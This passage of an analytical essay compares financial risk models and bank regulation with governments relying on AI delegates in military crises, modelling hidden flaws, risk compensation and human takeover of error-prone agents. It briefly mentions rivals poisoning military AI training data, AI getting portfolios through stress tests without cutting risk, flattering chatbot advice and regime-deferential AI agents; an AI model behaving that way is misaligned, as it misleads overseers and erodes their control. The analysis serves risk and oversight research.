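More testing would solve part of this problem. Suppose a crisis has ten features that can each be present or absent, such as a deadline, a losing position or a recent accident, which gives 1,024 combinations. To show that a model fails less than 1% of the time in every combination, testers would need about 300 games without a failure for each, or roughly 307,000 in all. Payne's 21 games produced about 37,000 words of reasoning each, so the full set would run to more than 11 billion words. A government could probably afford this, though it would be expensive, whereas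 no bank could ever have bought as much information about a market crash. The tests would still not show how the model responds to an eleventh feature that nobody had thought of.

The designers of a simulation also have to invent the rival's behaviour. They can guess how a rival would respond to a government known to rely on an AI adviser, or have another model play the rival, as Payne did. Either way, the simulated responses are based on past behaviour, and a real rival may act differently once it has studied the adviser.

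A failure in a simulated crisis is usually more informative than a success. One failure shows that a model can do something there was no sign of in its ordinary record, as GPT-5.2 did. If a model gets through 300 simulated crises of one kind without failing, a government can reasonably conclude that it fails in fewer than 1% of crises like those, provided the model did not recognise the test and nobody has since replaced it with a new version. The government must then decide whether a risk of up to 1% is acceptable with so much at stake. It also has no estimate of how often the model would fail in kinds of crisis that nobody simulated.

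## Whether rival states would take more risk behind trusted AI delegates

A government that can't estimate how often its AI adviser would fail in an untested kind of crisis can still protect itself by getting into few crises. But the argument from finance predicts that it would get into more, because the adviser's good record would make each crisis look safer. A state has no exact equivalent of the money that funds and banks borrowed, but it has other ways to take on more commitments than it could safely back.

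### Commitments, reserves and deadlines

A state can take more risk by promising more than it could deliver all at once. Suppose a state with ten brigades has promised to defend three allies, each of which would need six. Its promises add up to 18 brigades, so its leverage, in a loose sense, is 1.8 to 1. It can keep any one promise but not two at once. If each ally has a 5% chance of being attacked in a given year, and the attacks are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.7%. They probably aren't independent, because a rival may choose to attack a second ally while the army is busy defending the first. If the attacks always came together, the chance would be 5%.

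Such a promise also resembles the stock index options that LTCM sold, because it brings influence every year and requires little until somebody calls on it.

A state can also keep fewer troops, less ammunition or less warning time than a bad crisis would require. Or it can make more probes, which are small moves, such as sailing a warship through disputed waters, that test a rival's resolve and usually end quietly. These choices save money or gain something in ordinary years, so a government that trusts its adviser to see trouble coming has a reason to take more of these risks. How far it goes depends on how much danger its leaders will tolerate, much as a financial firm's risk-taking depends on its risk limit.

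A crisis deadline is like a margin call. An overcommitted government that gets an ultimatum must find troops quickly, back down or escalate. Reserves give it more time, as spare cash does for a fund. But a fund that sells ends up smaller and safer, whereas a government that backs down may encourage the next demand, so it has a stronger reason to escalate.

A parallel to the crowded trade is harder to find among rival states. LTCM's imitators held the same positions and had to sell them at the same time. Rival states that consulted similar models might make the same mistake at the same time, but it is uncertain whether they would use similar models.

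### Twenty confrontations instead of two

A safer delegate could leave a state in more danger, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a state's leaders will accept a 2% chance of uncontrolled escalation each year, and each confrontation carries a 1% chance, so they can enter two a year. They then acquire a delegate whose record suggests a 0.1% chance per confrontation. At that rate, twenty confrontations a year carry a 2% risk, so leaders who use their whole allowance enter twenty.

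Now suppose the delegate also has a flaw that never appeared in its record and adds 0.5% to the risk of each confrontation. The true risk is 0.6%, which is still lower than the 1% the state faced before. Over a year, however, the chance of disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.006)²⁰ ≈ 11%

| Confrontations a year | Yearly risk the leaders believe they run | True yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
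| 3 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 11 | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 11.3% |

With three confrontations a year, the state is a little safer than it was without the delegate, but with four it is in more danger. At twenty, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years is 70%, compared with 18% without the delegate. The delegate and its flaw are the same in every row, so the result depends on how much of the measured safety the leaders give up by entering more confrontations.

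More generally, let T be the yearly risk the leaders accept, m the measured risk of a confrontation and h the hidden addition. Leaders who use their whole allowance enter T/m confrontations, and the true yearly risk is roughly

T × (1 + h/m)

The compounded figure is slightly lower. If the leaders had estimated the risk from the record at 0.5% instead of 0.1%, they would have entered only four confrontations, each with a true risk of 1%, for a yearly risk of about 4%. So a developer who makes the delegate better at handling ordinary crises, without removing the hidden flaw, increases the danger to a state that responds by entering as many more confrontations as the better record seems to allow.

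Entering more confrontations could be rational, because the extra eighteen may gain the state something. Leaders might conceivably accept a yearly risk of 11% if they knew about it, but they mistakenly believe the risk is 2%.

Safety engineers call the general pattern "risk compensation", in which people respond to seatbelts or better brakes by taking more risks. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a paper on AI agents whose mistakes are easy to undo, describes the effect and notes that researchers have long debated it. The size of the effect matters because, in the illustration, leaders who used only one-eighteenth of their new allowance would still be better off.

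### AI systems that stay or run

The illustration covers how a state gets into trouble. The most developed model of what happens once trouble starts comes from finance. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) consider many investors, some human and some AI, who must each decide after a shock whether to stay or run. Running means selling assets or withdrawing funding, and it pays 0 whatever happens. Staying costs c, for example the cost of financing a position, and earns b if there is no crisis. An investor who stays therefore gets b − c if there is no crisis and loses c if there is one.

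The system's resilience is θ, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ. Nobody sees θ exactly. Each investor gets a noisy signal of it and runs if the signal is bad enough. An investor on the borderline has no idea what the others will do, and treats every possible share of runners as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then θ, so staying is worth θ × b − c on average. This is zero when

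θ = c / b

Below that threshold, investors run and cause the crisis they feared. If staying costs 3 and earns 10, a run brings down any system with resilience below 0.3.

AI may change the outcome by reading the signals more precisely. This leaves the threshold where it was but makes behaviour on either side more uniform, so fewer investors run needlessly above it and almost all run below it. AI systems may also rely on the same data and methods. When investors give enough weight to shared information, the same level of resilience can lead to either calm or a run, depending on what they expect of one another.

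The third change is speed. In the model, a human who tries to run gets out with probability p, while an AI system always does. If μ is the share of AI investors, the threshold becomes

θ = (c / b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the resilience threshold is 0.30 with no AI investors, 0.40 when half the investors are AI and 0.50 when all of them are. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive if all the investors were human but not if half were AI. Faster investors withdraw more money, which gives everyone else more reason to leave early.

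Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will probably reduce day-to-day volatility and increase tail risk. If they are right, AI would cause both the calm record and the hidden danger, and watching the record for longer would only make users more confident. They base this conclusion on theory and do not test it on market data.

The model also starts after the investors have taken their positions. It covers how losses spread, which is the fifth step of the argument, and doesn't address whether trust in AI leads anyone to take a larger position. The paper mentions that possibility only in passing, where it says that if AI systems set margins too low, this would both encourage risky positions and make them riskier.

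### What carries over to a crisis between states

The fear of moving last is the part of the financial case that applies best to rival states. A government that expects an attack has a reason to act first, and a rival that knows this has a reason to act even sooner.

The model's payoffs fit rival states less well. An investor who runs early is safe and is too small to cause a crisis alone, whereas a government that attacks early is at war, and either of two rival states can start a crisis by itself. A government deciding whether to strike first therefore has much more reason to hold back than an investor deciding whether to run. Milder steps, such as dispersing aircraft, calling up reserves and raising the alert level, are closer to the model because they protect a government whether or not war follows, and they also alarm its rival.

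Speed could increase or reduce the pressure to act early. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) describes autonomous weapons that cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from minutes to seconds. A slower rival may feel it has to move early. But a fast defence also reduces what an attacker gains by surprise, which makes waiting safer. The model has no equivalent of this second effect, since an investor who stays through a crisis always loses c.

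Allies are more likely than rivals to have the same information. NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Ukraine has its own battlefield systems, and the Belfer Center reports that researchers at a Chinese university have used the Chinese model DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Payne found systematic differences between models in simulated nuclear crises, and thinks that how a real one unfolds could depend on which systems the two sides used. So the closest thing to a crowded trade may be an alliance whose members all consult versions of one system, miss the same danger and commit themselves to the same cause.

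Similar models could even help between rivals. If each side's adviser gives it a 70% chance of winning a war, at least one adviser is badly wrong and neither government sees much reason to compromise. Two copies of the same model with the same data would agree about the odds, which should make a settlement easier. Similar models do harm when they share a mistake about the danger itself, for example if both are too sure that the other side will back down. Suppose two rivals each start twenty confrontations a year, each with a true 0.6% risk of disaster. Each rival counts only its own twenty, but together they face forty, and the yearly chance of disaster is 21%.

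### Where a state is unlike a bank

The response would probably be weaker than in the illustration, because no head of government works to a written ceiling of 2% a year. A trader under a VaR limit can use the extra room as soon as measured risk falls, without persuading anyone, whereas a cabinet has to decide on each confrontation, and ministers can object for reasons unrelated to the estimate. Even banks with numerical rules responded only partially. The German banks used about a third of the extra lending that their lower capital requirements allowed. Leaders who used a third of their new allowance would enter eight confrontations a year, for a true risk of 4.7%. At the Wall Street investment banks, leverage was typically 30% to 40% higher when measured risk had halved. Leaders who responded that strongly to a tenfold fall would enter five or six confrontations a year, for a true risk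 of 3.0% to 3.5%. Governments may not behave like either group of banks, but with a hidden flaw this large, even a modest response would take the state past the 2% its leaders meant to accept.

The lack of a number also removes a safeguard, because nobody can prove that a government has exceeded a risk tolerance it never wrote down. Numbers do exist lower in the chain of command. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Israel's use of Lavender, a system that searched databases for suspected combatants in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. A required confidence level is much like a risk limit. If a new version of the software reports higher confidence about the same people, more of them qualify as targets even though no commander has relaxed the rule.

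Feedback is also much rarer for states. A trading desk gets a result every day, while a state may go years between serious crises. By the rule of three, a delegate would need about 3,000 confrontations without an escalation to support an estimated escalation risk of 0.1%. No government could wait that long, and a careful one would distrust the estimate, so the argument from finance is weaker here. But if leaders did trust it, perhaps because the delegate had done well at routine work, feedback would be too rare to correct their mistake. In the illustration, the state has an 89% chance of getting through its first year unharmed and a 55% chance of getting through five. If it got through all five, it would have had a hundred successes and would probably be more confident than at the start.

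When LTCM failed, other firms put in new capital and wound its positions down gradually. Allies can send a defeated state money and weapons, but nobody can restore a destroyed city. The loss in the fifth step could therefore be far worse than anything in finance. This should also make leaders more careful beforehand than banks that can hope for a bailout, although a government that expects a powerful ally to rescue it is more like a bank.

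Leaders may also bear the loss themselves, unlike a trader who keeps the bonuses from good years after a bad one. The opening strikes on Iran hit its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son now leads the country. O'Connor reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November midterm elections. Such personal danger should discourage a leader from using a low estimate to excuse a risk he knows is high, but it won't restrain one who sincerely believes the estimate. A leader who expects to lose power anyway also has little more to lose from a gamble.

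Some leaders may also choose advisers who will not warn them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, argues in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that authoritarian rulers often distrust their officers and may replace them with loyal AI agents. Agents built to defer to the regime would probably support whatever policy the ruler already preferred. This is a prediction, and she gives no examples.

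States are in a worse position than LTCM because their rivals look for weak points in the delegate. Other firms traded against LTCM in its last weeks but were indifferent to it for most of its life. According to the Belfer Center, an adversary can attack a military AI system by corrupting its training data, feeding it false readings during operation or exploiting a hidden weakness in the commercial model it is built on. A rival that finds a flaw can trigger it whenever that is useful, even if the flaw would otherwise appear in only one confrontation out of 200. The rival would seldom want uncontrolled escalation, which would hurt it too, and would more often use the flaw to win a concession. Even so, a rival that tricks a delegate into underestimating the rival's strength may cause the delegate's government to push harder than either side intended.

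Finally, unlike a VaR model, a delegate acts as well as measures risk. It might find a compromise or advise against a probe, and in that case some of the safety in its record is real. Its conduct can also change when conditions do, as GPT-5.2's did under deadlines. A single wrong estimate can affect both what the delegate reports and what it recommends. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked a language model to judge 640 invented scenarios for military intervention, running each 100 times. The model scored intervention at around 30 out of 100 on average, so it was not especially inclined to support it. Its support depended most on public backing at home and the probability of success. The scenarios stated that probability, but a real delegate would have to estimate it, and an overestimate would make it more likely to recommend war.

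LTCM had a related problem because it used the same data to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Suppose a delegate considers a hundred possible confrontations, each with a true risk of 1%, and its estimates vary widely because it has little evidence. If it recommends the twenty that look safest, it will mostly pick ones whose risk it has underestimated. It may report a risk of 0.1% for each, but their combined yearly risk is 18%, even though the delegate has no hidden flaw and its estimates across all hundred are right on average.

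### What armed forces use now

Public sources from 2025 and 2026 show that several armed forces use AI to support decisions in war. Kahn and colleagues name Gospel and Lavender in Israel, Maven in the United States, and Delta, GisArta and Kropyva in Ukraine, where the systems combine sensor data and offer recommendations. They say most military systems of this type are still in development.

Maven's growth is the best documented. The Pentagon official James Mazol said in September 2026 that it had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March, so the two counts probably measure different things. Mazol linked the growth to the Iran war and said that people sign up "once they see the power of it". In October the US Marine Corps opened the system to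 all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Maven is also expanding from intelligence work into modelling, simulation and decisions about where to place forces, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Danielsson and Uthemann predicted this kind of expansion in finance. But simulation and logistics may be reasonable uses of the software, and the expansion alone doesn't show that anyone trusts it too much.

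The evidence on reserves is suggestive but indirect. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference where Mazol also spoke that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He then questioned whether supply chains could support fighting at that pace for months or years, and said the department had previously underestimated how long wars would last. According to ExecutiveGov, he also said the war had shown a need for a clearer view of munitions stocks. Finding targets faster than ammunition can be replaced resembles leverage. But nothing Stanley said suggests that the Pentagon kept smaller stocks because it trusted Maven, and governments underestimated the length of wars long before AI.

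It is even less clear whether AI influenced the decision to go to war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed their tasks as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The AI critic Gary Marcus speculates in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that flattering answers from a chatbot could have swayed senior officials. He calls the piece a "hot take", and it starts from a diplomat's remarks that Marcus paraphrased from memory. A reader replied that, just before the war, DeepSeek had put the odds of successfully replacing Iran's regime at close to zero. If so, anyone who trusted DeepSeek's estimate would have been more cautious.

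### Evidence about trust and evidence about risk

Many authors expect military AI to make war more likely. The Belfer Center argues that autonomous weapons may lower the political and moral barriers to conflict because fewer soldiers die. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that faster systems leave less time for human judgement and may fail in situations outside their training data. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither work measures the effect on the likelihood of war.

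The experiment by Kahn and colleagues does measure trust. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI system or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. Trained officers may therefore be less easily misled than critics fear.

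The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the answer a person had already given.

Another of its results is closer to the argument from finance. Some advisers were described as extensively tested and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% of the time otherwise, whether the source was human or AI. The public made almost no distinction between the two levels of testing. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, and it is also the second step of the argument, in which a good record creates trust. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently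 accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Distrust can also cause harm. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. A government that ignored its AI advisers because of the financial precedent could make the same kind of mistake.

The closest evidence for greater risk-taking concerns a weapon rather than an adviser. Schneider ran wargames in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a new cyber capability against the enemy's nuclear command system. Although they were told that the extent and duration of its effects were uncertain, they routinely overestimated it, which made them more likely to launch first strikes on nuclear arsenals. The tendency was strongest among players who knew least about nuclear strategy. Confidence in a technology can therefore lead people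 to take a terrible risk. But the players had seen no record of success, and they had a motive to believe in the weapon because they had no good way out. That motive would be much weaker for a government choosing in peacetime how many confrontations to enter.

None of these studies gives direct evidence of the third step, in which a government makes more threats, enters more confrontations or keeps smaller reserves because its AI adviser has a good record. Secrecy may be part of the reason. Garcia notes that states closely guard information about their military AI, and Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts have urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share as much with the public as it used to.

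Researchers could test the step without access to secrets. They could give officers the same series of disputes and the same adviser, tell half of them that the adviser had been right 20 times and the other half that it had been right 2,000 times, and count how many disputes each group escalated and how many troops it held in reserve. If the group that heard about the longer record took no more risk, the argument would be much weaker. If that group did take more risk, the evidence would still be limited, because officers in a game don't risk losing a real war.

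## What finance changed afterwards and whether it would work between states

Regulators never settled whether firms had believed their risk models or used them as an excuse, but a limit that doesn't depend on the model restrains firms either way. After 2008, regulators introduced several such limits, along with better ways of measuring and testing risk. Their response to LTCM had been milder. In 1999 the President's Working Group called for more disclosure and stricter lending standards, but did not propose a direct cap on hedge funds' borrowing.

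### Capital that a low risk estimate cannot reduce

The leverage ratio is the simplest of the new limits. It compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, whatever their measured risk, and the international minimum is 3%. UBS's super-senior tranches needed little capital because they seemed almost riskless, but a 3% ratio would have required $1.5 billion against the $50 billion holding. UBS lost $21.7 billion on the tranches, far more than that capital could have absorbed, so the ratio would have helped mainly by discouraging the position. If the tranches earned a margin of 0.1% a year (an invented figure), UBS would have made $50 million a year, a return of about 3% on the required capital.

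The United States has recently loosened its version. Its largest bank groups used to need the 3% minimum plus a fixed buffer of 2%. A rule effective from 1 April 2026 sets the buffer at half of each group's surcharge for systemic importance, capped at 1% for subsidiary banks (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A subsidiary at that cap can have exposures of 25 times its capital. The leverage requirement is now lower than the risk-based one for all the largest groups, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025), so it usually acts only as a backstop. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dissented because he thought the change could weaken that backstop and increase systemic risk (Orrick, 2025).

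German banks reported low risk estimates when those estimates determined their capital requirements. A floor on model-based requirements addresses this separate problem. Under a rule agreed in 2017, a bank's models cannot reduce its overall requirement below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. If the formula implies $8 of capital per $100 of loans and the bank's models imply $3, the bank must hold $5.80.

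In March 2026 American regulators proposed to stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk (Orrick, 2026). Banks could still use models for trading, but only with a supervisor's approval for each desk (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). The proposal rejects the floor for these trading models (Mondaq, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*). On 1 December the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, testified that she expected to finalise the rules shortly, but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

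### Measuring the losses beyond VaR

In 2009 the Basel Committee also told banks to calculate a second risk figure, stressed VaR, from a year of severe losses such as 2008, and to add it to the VaR from recent data. This weakens the permission effect, in which calm markets allow larger positions. Suppose daily volatility was 2% in the stressed year and now falls from 1% to 0.5%. The sum of the stressed and current figures falls only from 3% to 2.5%, so the same capital supports a position 20% larger, rather than the doubling that recent data alone would allow.

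Stressed VaR still does not measure how bad the worst days are. Expected shortfall does, because it is the average loss on the days beyond the VaR threshold. Take two portfolios and 1,000 equally likely days. Each portfolio loses more than $10 million on 25 of those days, so both have a VaR of $10 million at 97.5%. The first loses $12 million on every one of its bad days. The second loses $12 million on 24 of them and $500 million on the other. The expected shortfall is $12 million for the first and

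(24 × 12 + 500) / 25 = $31.5 million

for the second.

The calculation works only if the data include the $500 million day. A 250-day history will miss a one-in-1,000 day 78% of the time, and the two portfolios will then look equally safe.

In 2016, the Basel Committee issued new trading-book rules that base models on expected shortfall, measured over a stressed period. The European Union has adopted the rest of the Basel package but postponed these rules twice because other jurisdictions were also late. In June 2026, the European Commission adopted an act to apply them from 1 January 2027, unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. The act includes a multiplier that offsets increases in capital requirements for three years (European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*).

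Expected shortfall may end up mattering less than its designers intended. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that UBS and the Bank of Montreal, which are already under the new rules, both chose the supervisors' standard formula over their own models. Dealers are disputing the formula too. They want a new correlation parameter, reported by Wilkes (2026) in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, that would give them credit for diversification across asset classes, which LTCM's partners also thought they had.

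### Outside tests and critics with influence

Supervisory stress tests include disasters that are missing from the price history. In the spring of 2009 the Federal Reserve tested 19 large bank groups against a deeper recession and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. It has since tested large banks regularly, using its own scenarios and models, so a bank cannot improve its result by adjusting its own model.

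A bank can still choose positions that do well in the test. Danielsson warns that AI could get a portfolio through a stress test without changing its underlying risk. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to seek comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Publishing the models helps outsiders find mistakes in them but also makes them easier to exploit.

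Independent validation is meant to catch a bad model inside the bank. US guidance from 2011 called for "effective challenge", or critical analysis by people other than the model's developers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced that guidance but kept the idea. A challenger needs expertise, independence and enough standing to get the model changed. The quants who distrusted the Gaussian copula had the expertise but not the standing. Banks should also consider whether several models could fail together because they share data or assumptions.

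The new guidance is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. They plan to ask the industry for information about these systems, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). For now, banks must work out their own controls for the systems that most resemble AI delegates.

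### March 2020, Archegos and the gilt market

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors sold even US government bonds to raise cash. Many hedge funds had to unwind a convergence trade much like LTCM's, in which they had bought these bonds with borrowed money and sold futures against them. The large banks, which held far more capital than in 2008, stayed solvent. But governments were supporting borrowers, and the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds in about a month, so nobody knows how the banks would have done without that help.

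The leverage ratio may have made the problem worse. A bank that bought government bonds from panicked sellers needed as much capital for them as for risky loans, and the Federal Reserve exempted the bonds from the ratio for a year. VaR estimates also adjusted slowly, and banks' losses exceeded them so often that European supervisors softened the penalties for failed backtests.

Archegos, which invested the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, collapsed a year later. It had used swaps with several banks to build enormous positions in a few shares, and no bank knew the total. An investigation commissioned by Credit Suisse found that the bank had accepted initial margin averaging 7.5%, which allows leverage of about 13 to 1. Banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. LTCM's lenders had made much the same mistake, and the reforms had not prevented it with this kind of client.

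British pension funds got into trouble in September 2022 with positions that were supposed to reduce risk. They had borrowed to buy gilts (UK government bonds) so that their assets would move in line with the pensions they owed. Suppose a fund holds £100 of gilts on £40 of capital, and a rise in yields of one percentage point cuts the gilts' value by about 20%. The fund's capital halves, and its leverage increases from 2.5 times capital to 4 times. After a government budget alarmed investors, long-term yields rose by more than one percentage point within days. The funds' forced sales pushed yields up further until the Bank of England intervened and bought about £19 billion of gilts. British authorities have since told such funds to hold enough collateral to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, regardless of how unlikely that rise is according to a model.

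All three episodes involved leverage at firms outside the banks' capital rules. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, estimates that non-banks hold about half of the world's financial assets. Tighter bank rules may have pushed leverage towards non-banks, but that is hard to prove, because LTCM was already outside the bank rules in 1998 and the pension funds had their own reasons to hedge. Banks also supplied much of the leverage. Vasileios Madouros, deputy governor of Ireland's central bank, said in November 2026 that the authorities still need better ways to find and address weaknesses in non-banks, according to Legal 500's *FIG Top 5 At 5* (2026).

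### Simple limits and the risks they miss

Madouros had earlier co-written the best-known argument for simple limits. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), he and Andrew Haldane, then both at the Bank of England, observed that a dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations of its flight, just by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. A complicated rule has many parameters, and when they are estimated from a short history, the rule tends to fit accidents of the past. Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 large banks and found that a plain leverage ratio was better than a ratio using risk weights at distinguishing the banks that failed in the crisis from those that survived.

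One objection to a crude limit is that it rewards hidden risk. Suppose a bank needs $3 of capital for any $100 asset. If government bonds earn 0.2% after funding costs and risky loans earn 3%, the bonds return about 7% on that capital and the loans return 100%. A bank constrained only by the leverage ratio would choose the loans. Travis Hill, then acting chair of the US deposit insurer, made a similar argument for easing the American ratio, saying that a binding ratio discourages banks from low-risk, low-return business (quoted in American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*).

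Haldane and Madouros's evidence comes largely from a period when most countries did not enforce a leverage ratio, so most banks had no reason to arrange their business around one. The ratio might predict failure less well now that banks have a reason to do so. Most regulators therefore use both kinds of rule. The leverage ratio eventually limits a bank that understates its risk, and the risk-based requirement limits one that fills its balance sheet with risky loans.

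### Limits on what a state can stake

In the earlier illustration, leaders who trusted a flawed delegate entered twenty confrontations a year and ran a true risk of 11%. A fixed cap of three confrontations a year would have kept the risk below the 2% they meant to accept, even if nobody had found the flaw. But if the delegate had no flaw, the cap would prevent seventeen confrontations a year that the state could have entered safely.

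A cap on the number of confrontations also has the same weakness as the leverage ratio. A government limited to three might choose the three with the most to gain, and if each carried a 5% risk, the total risk for the year would be about 14%. There is no common unit, like dollars on a balance sheet, for the size of a confrontation. A rival that knew about the cap could wait until the state had used its allowance and then make demands. The cap would have to exempt responses to attack, and in many disputes both sides say they are responding.

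A required reserve would be more practical. The state with ten brigades had promised three allies six brigades each. If it had to be able to defend any two allies at once, it would need two more brigades or smaller promises, however unlikely its delegate thought a double attack. The pension funds' collateral rule is similar, since it also requires them to be able to survive a specified event regardless of its probability. A rival gains less from learning about a reserve than about a cap, though it may find the extra brigades threatening.

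Someone still has to enforce the rule. A bank has a supervisor that can inspect its accounts, restrict its dividends and close it down. A democratic legislature can do part of this job through the budget, but an authoritarian ruler can drop the rule whenever it becomes inconvenient.

Enforcement between states is harder, even for bank rules, where the governments are mostly friendly and can audit the banks' accounts. The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until each jurisdiction adopts them. The EU delayed its trading-book rules because others had delayed theirs, and Mondaq notes that other countries may respond to American departures from the standards by relaxing their own rules.

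Arms control shows that rivals can sometimes agree on a cap if they can count what it covers. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed inspections, but the inspections stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired in February 2026. A rival can count missile silos by satellite, but it cannot see how much a government relies on software in a classified network. A treaty could therefore more easily limit the forces a delegate controls than how much its principal trusts it.

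### Testers, second models and time to decide

A state can adopt other remedies without a rival's consent. It could let outsiders test its delegate on extreme scenarios, provided they meet the three conditions for effective challenge: expertise, independence and standing. Expertise is the easiest to secure. Independence means the testers should not report to the commanders who use the system or the company that sells it. Standing is probably the hardest, because a bad result must lead to a limit on what the delegate may do, even if the armed forces want to use the delegate in a war already under way. The testers would also need access to secret plans and to the exact version in use. The scenarios should not be published, because the supplier could then train the model to pass them.

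Using different models for separate tasks would address LTCM's mistake of choosing positions and measuring their risk with the same data. In the earlier example, the delegate that made this mistake reported a 0.1% risk for each of twenty confrontations whose true risk was 1%. If a second model with separate evidence and unbiased errors assessed the same confrontations, its estimates would average about 1%, and the government would see that something was wrong.

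A second model that does not share the first one's mistakes is hard to find. Danielsson points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were trained on much the same data as the leading commercial ones. A state could reserve some of its evidence for the second model, but this would make the first somewhat less accurate.

Having time to decide protects against errors that nobody foresaw. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because failures combine in ways that designers cannot predict. People have little chance of correcting these failures if the system leaves no slack. In 2022 the Bank of England's purchases gave the pension funds a couple of weeks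 to raise cash. No institution can give a government two weeks in a military crisis, so the government has to secure that time in advance, with forces that can survive a first strike and stockpiles that let it wait.

A government could also require a fixed delay, with human review, before its most dangerous escalations. The delay would do little harm if the government could absorb an attack and respond later. If waiting might leave it unable to respond at all, leaders would be tempted to waive the delay in the kind of crisis it was meant for.

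Rivalry gives states a reason to resist all these limits, but Jackson argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage. Suppose one state gains 10 a year from AI and loses 6 to accidents, while a more careful rival starts two years later, gains 8 and loses 2. The careful state catches up by the end of the sixth year and stays ahead. The argument applies better to frequent, survivable accidents than to a rare war, because a reckless state may be ahead for decades before such a war happens.

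### When a human should take back control

All these limits could apply before a crisis. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, consider a delegate already at work that has started to make mistakes. They treat errors as clustered, because an AI agent that misreads a situation may base its next decisions on the misreading. The rate of new errors is then

current rate = baseline rate + a fading contribution from each past error

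This is called a Hawkes process. Suppose the baseline is 0.1 errors an hour, and each error raises the rate by 0.3, an effect that fades by about 39% every hour. Just after a single error, the rate is 0.4, four times the baseline. After three hours without another, it is down to 0.17. Each error directly causes 0.6 more on average, so one chance error leads to an average of 2.5 errors, including the original.

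Yan and colleagues checked whether past errors help to predict new ones in two sets of records. In the first, they fitted models to coding agents' work and tested them on 78 further sessions containing 52 errors. The second covered 9,017 decisions by agents facing conflicting goals, and 270 of those decisions ended in failure. In both sets, models that included the error history predicted better. Yan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, partly because the labels for the coding errors are provisional.

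They then simulated a project that could be under human or AI control. The human costs more but can check the AI's work, which makes further errors less likely. A learning algorithm uses the error history to set how hard to check and how urgently to hand control over. Its score weighs the project's quality against operating costs, handoff costs and instability. Higher scores are better, and all are negative because of the costs.

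| Policy | Score when AI starts in control | Score when human starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switching | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | n/a |
| Human throughout | n/a | −96.0 |

When AI started in control, the learned policy gave the human control 0.9% of the time if errors triggered one another half as strongly as in the main setting, and 73.6% of the time if they did so one and a half times as strongly. The human's fixed cost mattered about as much. Raising it from 75% to 125% of its normal level cut human control from 76.0% of the time to 13.7% and increased errors. Rivalry could have a similar effect on states by making human review riskier, since an opponent can exploit the delay.

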